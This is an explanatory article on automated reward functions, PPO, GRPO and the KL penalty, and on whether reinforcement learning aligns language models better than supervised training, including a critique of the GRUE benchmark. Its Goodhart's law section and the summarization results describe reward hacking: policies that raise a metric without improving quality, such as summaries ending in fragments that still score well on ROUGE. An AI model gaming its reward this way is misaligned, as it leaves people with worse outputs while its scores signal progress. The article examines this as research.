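# Benchmarks that score language models with automated reward functions, and whether reinforcement learning aligns models to preferences better than supervised training

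## What an automated reward function is, and how models are trained on preferences

In language-model benchmarks, alignment means training a model to produce the outputs people would choose. Asking people to judge the outputs measures this directly, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an automated reward function instead. This is a program that takes a model's output, usually with the prompt and sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a number. Researchers can use the same function to score finished models in a benchmark and to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, the function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

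Supervised training, the older alternative to reinforcement learning, teaches a model to reproduce given texts. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on GRUE, a benchmark of seven tasks scored by reward functions, and concluded that reinforcement learning is generally better at aligning models to human preferences. How far that conclusion holds depends on where the scores come from and how each kind of training uses them.

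### Text as a series of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of those choices:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

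Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, map this onto reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the full response. The model is the policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions. Nothing in the environment is random, because each action only appends a token to the text.

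The difficulty is the number of possible actions. Ramamurthy and colleagues put the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{94}$ different 20-token responses. The reward in this setting also usually arrives only once, when the response ends. A summary might get 0.41 as a whole, with no indication of which words raised the score and which lowered it.

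A score computed by counting shared words is also not differentiable with respect to the model's weights, so ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. The main technical advantage of reinforcement learning here is that it needs only the score, not its gradient.

### The kinds of reward function

The earliest kind of automated reward function, from machine translation and summarization, counts the words that an output shares with a human-written reference. BLEU appeared in 2002, ROUGE in 2004 and METEOR in 2005. A sentence pair from *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) shows how they differ. The system's translation is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience".

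BLEU is based on precision, the share of the output that also occurs in the reference. Here that is six of six single words, four of five word pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word runs. The geometric mean of those fractions is about 0.60, which BLEU lowers a little because the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE is based on recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, which for single words is six of seven, or 0.86. METEOR combines precision and recall, with most of the weight on recall, and accepts word stems and synonyms as matches. It also subtracts a small penalty for the break where "then" is missing. Its formula gives this pair a score of about 0.85.

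These metrics match human ratings better for whole systems than for individual translations. Banerjee and Lavie compared average scores for seven Chinese-to-English systems with average human ratings, and found a correlation of 0.964 for METEOR and 0.817 for BLEU, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they compared METEOR with the ratings translation by translation within each system, the correlation fell to 0.331. Reinforcement learning rewards individual outputs, so the lower figure is the relevant one. BLEU has the further problem that its geometric mean drops to zero whenever an individual output shares no run of four words with the reference.

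Learned metrics were meant to measure more than surface wording. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the latter is closer in meaning to the reference. BERTScore uses BERT, a neural network that turns each token into a vector reflecting its context. It pairs every token in one sentence with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. It does this in both directions, then combines the two averages into one score.

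*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) also fits the network to human ratings. It first trains BERT on about 6.5 million artificially damaged or paraphrased sentences, then on a few thousand ratings of real translations. On a 2017 translation test, its agreement with human rankings (Kendall's tau, where 1 is again perfect) averaged 0.625, against 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU. All three scored lower on the noisier 2018 test, where BLEURT fell to 0.356. Sellam and colleagues also warn about drift, since a metric fitted to the systems of 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. Reinforcement learning produces that kind of drift by design, because the policy keeps moving away from the kind of text the metric was trained on.

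A reward function based on a classifier needs no reference text. In GRUE's film-review task, the model continues a partial review, and a sentiment classifier sets the reward by estimating how positive the result is. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) categorizes this set-up as reinforcement learning without a human in the loop. People labeled the reviews used to train the classifier, but nobody compared the model's outputs.

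A reward model puts such comparisons at the centre. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people saw four candidate outputs for a prompt and chose one, and the researchers fitted a network to predict those choices. Later work mostly uses pairs. The usual assumption is that people prefer response $A$ to response $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

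where $r$ is the network's score. A gap of 1 means people should choose $A$ about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only differences count, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

Researchers then began using language models as judges (LLM judges). A researcher gives a strong model an instruction and two replies, asks which reply is better, and uses the verdict as the reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes training on such verdicts as a response to the cost of human annotation. The judge needs no additional training, and the researcher can change its criteria by editing the prompt.

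Where the task allows it, programmatic checks can score outputs without relying on opinion. A program can run generated code against tests, or check whether a sentence contains all the words the prompt required. One of GRUE's tasks includes this second check. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains on mathematics problems and rewards only the correctness of the answer. Such checks are hard to dispute but narrow, since a correct answer can still be rude or unreadable.

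Rubrics are meant to extend checking to open-ended tasks. A person or a model writes a list of requirements for a particular prompt. For a question about a medicine, the list might require the reply to state the dose, mention alcohol, tell the patient when to call a doctor and avoid jargon. A judge marks each item, and a reply that meets three of four equally weighted items gets 0.75. The requirements are explicit, but the judge is usually a language model, and some of its errors carry over into the score.

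### From imitation to policy gradients

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts with target responses and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. Each update raises the probability of the target text, token by token. Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of the model's own responses, and the gradient of that objective looks surprisingly similar:

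$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

SFT and policy-gradient methods both change the log-probability the model assigns to texts. SFT uses texts from the dataset and weights them all equally, while a policy-gradient method uses texts the model writes and weights each according to its reward.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT can be written as reinforcement learning with an odd reward. An exact copy of the target earns one divided by the probability the model currently assigns to it, and any other output, even an excellent paraphrase, earns zero. This reward describes human preference poorly, though that hardly matters if the targets are good and plentiful.

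The raw policy gradient is noisy. If every reward lies between 5 and 6, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad. Practical methods therefore replace the reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates the policy's usual reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the resulting estimator as the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability. The update then makes a response more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

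Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds a limit on each step. It compares the new policy with the old one that produced the samples, through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ for each token $a_t$ in its context $s_t$. The objective, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) states it, is

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

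with $\hat{A}_t$ the estimated advantage. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token has a positive advantage. Once its probability has risen by 20%, the objective goes flat and there is nothing more to gain from raising it on this batch. For a token with a negative advantage the flat part begins after a 20% fall. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient can still correct the mistake. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, calls the result a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

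PPO normally gets its baseline from a value network, a second model that predicts the reward to come from a partial response. For language models that can mean training another large network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops it. The policy answers the same question $G$ times, and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

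If one answer in four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, and the update uses the same clipping as PPO. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* filters out such groups.

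### The KL penalty and its optimum

Clipping limits a single update. It does nothing to stop a thousand small updates from carrying the policy a long way from where it began. The usual remedy, already present in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, is to subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_0$, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

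$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Ramamurthy and colleagues apply the penalty to each token and adjust $\beta$ during training.

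This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting that for the reward turns the objective into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

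Take a prompt with only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At $\beta = 1$ the weights are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39, or 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum gives the fourth column. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, and raises C's probability to four fifths. A response that has zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability here, whatever its reward.

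The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward term as the evidence. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists a 2022 paper with Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, which recommends this reading in its title. The formula describes the model that training aims for, but PPO and GRPO use finite samples and a finite number of updates, so they may stop well short of it.

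*Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both omit the penalty when training models on mathematics, the former to encourage exploration. Omitting it seems a more reasonable risk when a program checks the answer than when a neural network estimates how much people would like it.

### Goodhart's law

Ramamurthy and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They worry about imperfect metrics built on neural networks, because it is easy to find nonsense that scores well on them. Training a policy to maximize such a metric is, in effect, a search for that nonsense. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score in ways that do not improve what the reward was meant to measure.

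The three-response example shows how this can happen even with the KL penalty in place. Suppose that response C has a true value of 0 but the reward function mistakenly gives it 2, while the other two scores are correct. Under the reference model, the average reward is 0.70 and the average true value is 0.30. At $\beta = 2$, the optimal policy's average reward is 1.03, and its average true value rises to 0.32 because some probability has moved from A to B. At $\beta = 1$, the reward is 1.35 and the true value is 0.29. At $\beta = 0.5$, the reward reaches 1.76 while the true value drops to 0.16.

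Over-optimization is the later part of that path, where true quality falls while the reward still rises. Anyone watching only the reward would see steady progress throughout. Under the formula, if the reward function overrates a response by $\delta$, the optimum multiplies that response's odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. An error of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A metric can therefore be accurate enough to rank existing systems and still be unsafe to train against at a low $\beta$.

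### Three things called "supervised"

Supervised training, in this comparison, usually means imitating human demonstrations. People write summaries or answers, and the model learns to assign them higher probability. If the reward function is later used to score the results, only the reinforcement learning policy has been trained on it. A win for reinforcement learning then doesn't separate the value of the reward signal from the value of the algorithm that used it. Reinforcement learning also usually follows supervised training. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the standard sequence as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then a reward model, then PPO, so the comparison is often between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

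Supervised training can also mean training a model on its own filtered outputs. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates several responses, a reward function selects the acceptable ones, and ordinary SFT runs on those. Supervised training then uses a reward function, as reinforcement learning does. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection and the samples are fresh, the first gradient step on the accepted outputs points in the same direction as the plain policy gradient. After that, rejection-sampling fine-tuning often makes many passes over the same batch, even though the policy has changed since generating it. It also never directly lowers the probability of a rejected response, whereas a policy gradient with a baseline does.

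The remaining meaning of supervised training is fitting a classification loss to preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as supervised training. Zhao and colleagues group the common offline form of preference optimization with SFT because both learn from text that the current policy did not generate, whereas Srivastava and Aggarwal classify DPO as a reinforcement-learning technique in their survey. If DPO outperformed PPO, the result would favor supervised learning under the first classification, but under the second it would only compare two reinforcement-learning methods.

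Whether reinforcement learning aligns models to preferences better than supervised training therefore depends on which supervised method the experimenters used as the baseline. If the baseline was trained on demonstrations, reinforcement learning has extra information about what the scorer rewards. If it was trained on filtered outputs, both methods use the same reward, and the comparison tests whether repeated sampling and negative feedback add anything. If it was trained with a loss on preference pairs, both methods begin with the same human choices, and the comparison tests whether a reward model and fresh samples improve the result enough to justify using them. Reinforcement learning could do better than training on demonstrations and still do worse than training on preference pairs.

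## Training on BLEU and ROUGE in translation and summarization, 2016 to 2021

Before GRUE, researchers spent several years using reinforcement learning to train translation and summarization models on BLEU and ROUGE, the word-overlap metrics they already used for testing. The scores usually rose, but it was less clear whether the text improved. By 2020, some researchers doubted that the reward had caused the higher scores.

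### Two faults in next-word training

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two faults in supervised training that reinforcement learning might fix. They called the first one exposure bias. During training, a supervised model predicts each word of a reference text from the correct words before it. At test time it has to continue from its own words, some of which are wrong, and it hasn't been trained to do that, so an early mistake tends to lead to more.

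The other fault is that the training loss differs from the test metric. The loss scores one word at a time and treats any word other than the reference's as wrong, whereas BLEU and ROUGE score the whole output and give partial credit, so a model can get better at predicting the next word without scoring higher on BLEU or ROUGE.

Earlier researchers had tried to reduce exposure bias by sometimes feeding the model its own predictions during training, while keeping the reference words as the targets. Ranzato and colleagues give an example of how this can teach the model a mistake. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk" so far, the next target is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice.

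REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method from 1992, deals with both faults because the model writes whole outputs itself and BLEU or ROUGE supplies the reward. But Ranzato and colleagues could not get it to converge from a randomly initialized model, which chooses from around 10,000 words at every step and almost never writes anything that scores well. Their solution, MIXER, begins with supervised training (a warm start). It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each output and keeps the supervised loss for the rest. The boundary moves back two or three words at a time until REINFORCE covers the whole output.

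MIXER beat plain supervised training on all three tasks tested. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on headline writing. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation of TED talks, and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions.

But the gains were specific to the metric. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the supervised model's 8.16, even though both metrics count words shared with the same reference. A model trained on BLEU scored 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues took this as a reason to train on whichever metric the test uses. It is also a reason to doubt that either score measured the quality of a headline, and they reported no human ratings to test this.

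### Whether readers saw the improvement

Google tried the method at a much larger scale. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) first trained English-to-French models on 36 million sentence pairs with a supervised loss. They then continued with reinforcement learning, keeping a small amount of the supervised loss to stabilize training.

BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so their reward was a variant called GLEU, which is the lower of precision and recall over all runs of one to four words. For example, the output "the president spoke to the audience" has 18 such runs, the reference "the president then spoke to the audience" has 22, and they share 13. Precision is 13/18, or 0.72, and recall is 13/22, or 0.59, so GLEU is 0.59.

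Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU score of a single English-to-French model from 38.95 to 39.92. On English to German, the test score fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although the development score rose by about 0.4. Changing how the system searched for translations produced part of the French gain without reinforcement learning. When the system searched only for the most probable translation, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. When the search also corrected for length and favored translations that covered the whole source sentence, the supervised model scored 31.4 and the reinforced model 32.2, which reduced the advantage of reinforcement learning from 1.7 points to 0.8.

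People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For this test, Wu and colleagues combined eight models into one system. Reinforcement learning raised the system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the raters gave it 4.44 with reinforcement learning and 4.46 without it.

Wu and colleagues suggested that the sample was too small, that the BLEU gain was too small, or that BLEU does not match what readers value. The first two explanations deserve some weight. An older phrase-based system in the same test had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a human rating of 3.87, which were 3.35 and 0.59 points below the scores of the neural model without reinforcement learning. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would add only 0.14 to the rating, which a sample of 500 sentences might not reveal. Still, the result gave Google little reason to do the extra training,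 and the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

In summarization, the gap between score and quality was obvious. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a reference summary. Starting from a supervised model, they tried reinforcement learning alone and mixed with the supervised loss. The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the output and reference share in the same order. For each article, the model generated one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. The second summary's score was the baseline for the first.

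Five people then rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores wrote the least readable summaries by a wide margin. Its most common failure was ending a summary with a string of sentence fragments. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary, because fragments can still match words in the reference.

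The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and better human ratings for "our model", but the score came from the model trained with reinforcement learning alone and the ratings came from the mixed model. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the reinforcement-only model out of its comparison because of its poor readability.

People rated the mixed model both more readable and more relevant than the supervised one, which is encouraging for reinforcement learning. The advantage is only about 0.3 points on each scale, and Paulus and colleagues gave no margin of error. The supervised loss seems to have kept the policy close to ordinary prose, as the KL penalty does in later work.

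Another option was to replace ROUGE with a reward learned from people's choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models to predict them. They compared these reward models with ROUGE through best-of-n sampling, which generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n optimizes harder for the score without changing the model's weights. As n grew, human ratings of the chosen summaries peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. Since this comparison involved no reinforcement learning, the gap came from ROUGE being a worse target, not from unstable training.

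ROUGE was also least informative about the better models. On pairs of summaries from the supervised models, it agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time. On pairs from the model trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. The references are part of the problem. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the first three sentences of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries, even though a summary identical to the reference would get a perfect ROUGE score.

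Reinforcement learning produced gains that people noticed when it used a learned reward model instead of ROUGE. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Longer summaries accounted for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized harder against an early version of the reward model, summary quality rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

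The supervised models in that experiment were trained on summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect as many high-quality demonstrations as comparisons. Their result therefore shows that human comparisons were useful, but not that supervised training would have done worse with the same labeling budget.

### Whether the reward caused the gains

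In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) accepted that BLEU scores rose after reinforcement learning but questioned whether the reward contributed to the increase.

REINFORCE learns only from the words the model samples. A pretrained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words, so it may never sample a better word that it ranks lower. REINFORCE also pushes up the probability of every sampled word with a positive reward, so words that were already likely become more likely. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

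The effect can occur even if every output gets the same reward. Suppose a model computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities, giving one word 0.9 and another 0.1. With a constant reward of 1, sampling the first word raises its score by 0.1 times the learning rate, and sampling the second lowers the first word's score by 0.9 times the learning rate. These changes cancel out on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. But each update has a 90% chance of raising the first word's score, and translation training rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, so the changes may not cancel out in practice.

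Choshen and colleagues first simulated a single word choice from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real translation system. The reward was 2 for the right word, 1 for other words in the initial top ten, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 updates, the right word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, it hardly moved even after a million updates. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

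A full German-to-English system scored 30.31 BLEU before reinforcement learning and 30.73 after training with a BLEU-based reward. With a constant reward of 1, which contains no information about quality, it reached 30.72. The BLEU-trained model's word choices had also become more concentrated, and earlier work on text generation had found that sharpening a model's distribution can improve results by itself. If sharpening fully explained the gain, reinforcement learning was unlikely to teach a model what people prefer.

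Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that a model has little left to learn from rewards on data it has already trained on. They therefore tested two settings. In one, the model had already trained on the TED talk translations for which it now received rewards. In the other, it had trained on a different collection and had to adapt to the talks. The BLEU scores were:

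| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on references | – | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the reward clearly mattered. The constant reward concentrated the model's probabilities more than any other method, but it made translations worse at the usual learning rate and added only 0.09 BLEU on average at a tenth of that rate. Subtracting the running average reward as a baseline added almost 2 BLEU points. Minimum risk training, which compares five sampled translations of each sentence, did better still, even though Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not maximize the expected reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that more varied sampling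 moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks.

These results refute the general claim that the reward makes no difference. They do not explain why a constant reward added 0.41 BLEU in the earlier experiment, which used different data and a different system. Much of the practical criticism still holds. Gains remained tiny where the model had already trained on the same data, and *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes strong recent systems as hard to improve. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that all these methods would fail without supervised pretraining. Where reference translations were available, supervised fine-tuning on them still beat the best reinforcement learning result by 2.3 points. Reinforcement learning was therefore most useful when researchers had a reward but no references. Both sides measured success in BLEU, so neither addressed whether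 readers would notice the gains.

Ramamurthy and colleagues cite Choshen and colleagues for the perception that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to language, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer as an example of its use to improve translation models. Critics considered the method much less stable than supervised training, and researchers disagreed about whether it was worth using when they could collect more supervised data instead. Ramamurthy and colleagues partly blamed the shortage of public benchmarks and code, noting that OpenAI's 2022 work with PPO and human preferences relied on a dataset that outsiders could not use for comparison. They built GRUE to test the question on public tasks, and measured fluency separately to catch policies that earn higher rewards with badly written text.

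## The GRUE benchmark: seven tasks scored by reward functions

Ramamurthy and colleagues built the General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation (GRUE) from existing language datasets, pairing each with a set of reward functions. A training method does well on GRUE if its models score highly on those functions and still write fluent text. The paper's abstract gives the number of tasks as six, but the paper lists seven and gives results for all of them.

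GRUE came with RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models on any reward function a researcher supplies. The library works with models from HuggingFace, a widely used public collection, and its first release included 16 metrics and four reinforcement-learning algorithms. One of the algorithms, NLPO, was new. It is a version of PPO that stops the model from sampling improbable tokens. Ramamurthy and colleagues presented the work in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, where it was labeled a "top 25% paper". On their project page, they called GRUE "ever-evolving" and offered it as guidance on when to use reinforcement learning and which tasks and metrics suit it.

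### The tasks and their metrics

| Dataset | What the model writes | Task metrics | Naturalness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A positive ending to a partial film review | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity |
| CommonGen | A sentence using a given set of words | CIDEr, ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, coverage | SPICE |
| CNN/Daily Mail | A summary of a news article | SummaC, ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore |
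| ToTTo | A sentence describing highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table | SacreBLEU, PARENT | BLEURT |
| WMT-16 | A German translation of English text | TER, chrF, ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore |
| NarrativeQA | An answer to a question about a story | ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore |
| DailyDialog | The next turn in a conversation | METEOR, intent classifier | BERTScore |

The task metrics measure whether the output does what the task requires, and some are specific to one kind of task. Coverage is the share of required words that appear in a CommonGen sentence. CIDEr, which comes from image captioning, counts runs of words that the output shares with several references and gives rare runs more weight. SummaC estimates whether a summary is consistent with its article, and PARENT compares a description with both the reference and the source table.

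GRUE checks fluency separately, using naturalness metrics. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, GPT-2, so a lower number means more ordinary prose. The other metrics all compare the text with references. SPICE measures whether a sentence mentions the same objects and relations as the references, while BERTScore and BLEURT measure similarity in meaning. On six of the seven tasks, the naturalness score is therefore partly another measure of closeness to a human-written answer.

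### One metric for training, several for grading

Ramamurthy and colleagues used the same pretrained model for every method on a given task, so that differences in the scores would come from the training. The model was GPT-2 (117 million parameters) for IMDB and Google's T5-base (220 million) for the other six tasks.

They compared five training methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's reference texts
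- PPO applied directly to the pretrained model
- NLPO applied directly to the pretrained model
- supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO
- supervised fine-tuning followed by NLPO

The zero-shot baseline was the pretrained model with a suitable prompt and no further training. On IMDB, the supervised model learned only from reviews labeled positive, since the task was to write positive endings.

Each reinforcement-learning run optimized a single reward, or occasionally a fixed combination of two or three metrics, but Ramamurthy and colleagues graded every model on all of the task's metrics. If a policy found a trick for raising METEOR, that score alone would not reveal it, but a simultaneous drop in BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE would. Comparing runs trained on different rewards also shows which metric is best to train on.

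For CommonGen, the main text lists the six rewards as CIDEr, METEOR, two versions of ROUGE, and two of BLEU. The appendix reports runs with a different set of six: ROUGE-1, an average of three ROUGE scores, METEOR, CIDEr, SPICE, and SPIDEr, which weights SPICE and CIDEr equally.

The mixture gives more protection when its metrics differ more from one another. NarrativeQA has eight task metrics, counting variants, but all of them measure overlap with a reference answer. A model could raise all eight by learning to imitate the references' vocabulary without answering the question.

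### What "generally better" means

The abstract says that reinforcement learning is "generally better" than supervised methods at aligning models to human preferences. A summary table in the same paper answers the question task by task, and its answers are less favorable:

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone beats supervised: metrics | People | Supervised plus reinforcement learning beats supervised: metrics | People |
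|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CommonGen | No | No | Yes | No |
| CNN/Daily Mail | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ToTTo | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| WMT-16 | No | – | Yes | – |
| NarrativeQA | No | – | Yes | – |
| DailyDialog | Yes | Yes | No | No |

By automatic metrics, reinforcement learning alone outperformed supervised training on two of the seven tasks, and adding it after supervised training did so on six. The abstract's claim is therefore defensible if "RL techniques" includes methods that begin with supervised training, but wrong if it means using reinforcement learning instead. The body of the paper concludes that the combination works best. The results support adding reinforcement learning after supervised training, which is a weaker finding than the abstract suggests.

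DailyDialog is the exception, because reinforcement learning alone beat both the supervised model and the versions with a warm start. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that the supervised model was poor, which would make it a bad starting point for reinforcement learning.

The text and the table disagree about summarization. According to the text, reinforcement learning "tends to perform better" than supervised training on both film reviews and summarization, where the pretrained models already had some ability. The table marks summarization as a loss for reinforcement learning alone. The underlying scores explain how both descriptions could appear in one paper:

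| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BLEU | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.401 | 0.175 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.099 | 0.993 |
| Zero-shot | 0.372 | 0.145 | 0.247 | 0.256 | 0.077 | 0.654 |
| Supervised | 0.411 | 0.177 | 0.276 | 0.309 | 0.108 | 0.654 |
| PPO, ROUGE-1 reward | 0.410 | 0.182 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.095 | 0.622 |
| PPO, METEOR reward | 0.408 | 0.178 | 0.276 | 0.301 | 0.109 | 0.527 |
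| Supervised plus PPO, METEOR reward | 0.426 | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.316 | 0.125 | 0.726 |

PPO alone scored slightly higher than supervised training on some ROUGE metrics but lower on METEOR and factual consistency. The appendix describes the two as "on par" on several metrics, which seems the best description. PPO alone scored below the supervised model on METEOR even when METEOR was its reward. Copying the article's first three sentences beat every trained model on METEOR and got an almost perfect score for consistency with the article.

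The result changed when supervised training came before reinforcement learning. The warm-started model beat the supervised one on all six of these metrics, including SummaC, which wasn't the reward. That is better evidence than a rise in METEOR alone.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also report that their 220-million-parameter model, given supervised training and then NLPO, outperformed every entry on the public ToTTo leaderboard at the time. Many of those entries were supervised models with at least three billion parameters, nearly 14 times as many. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning uses parameters efficiently.

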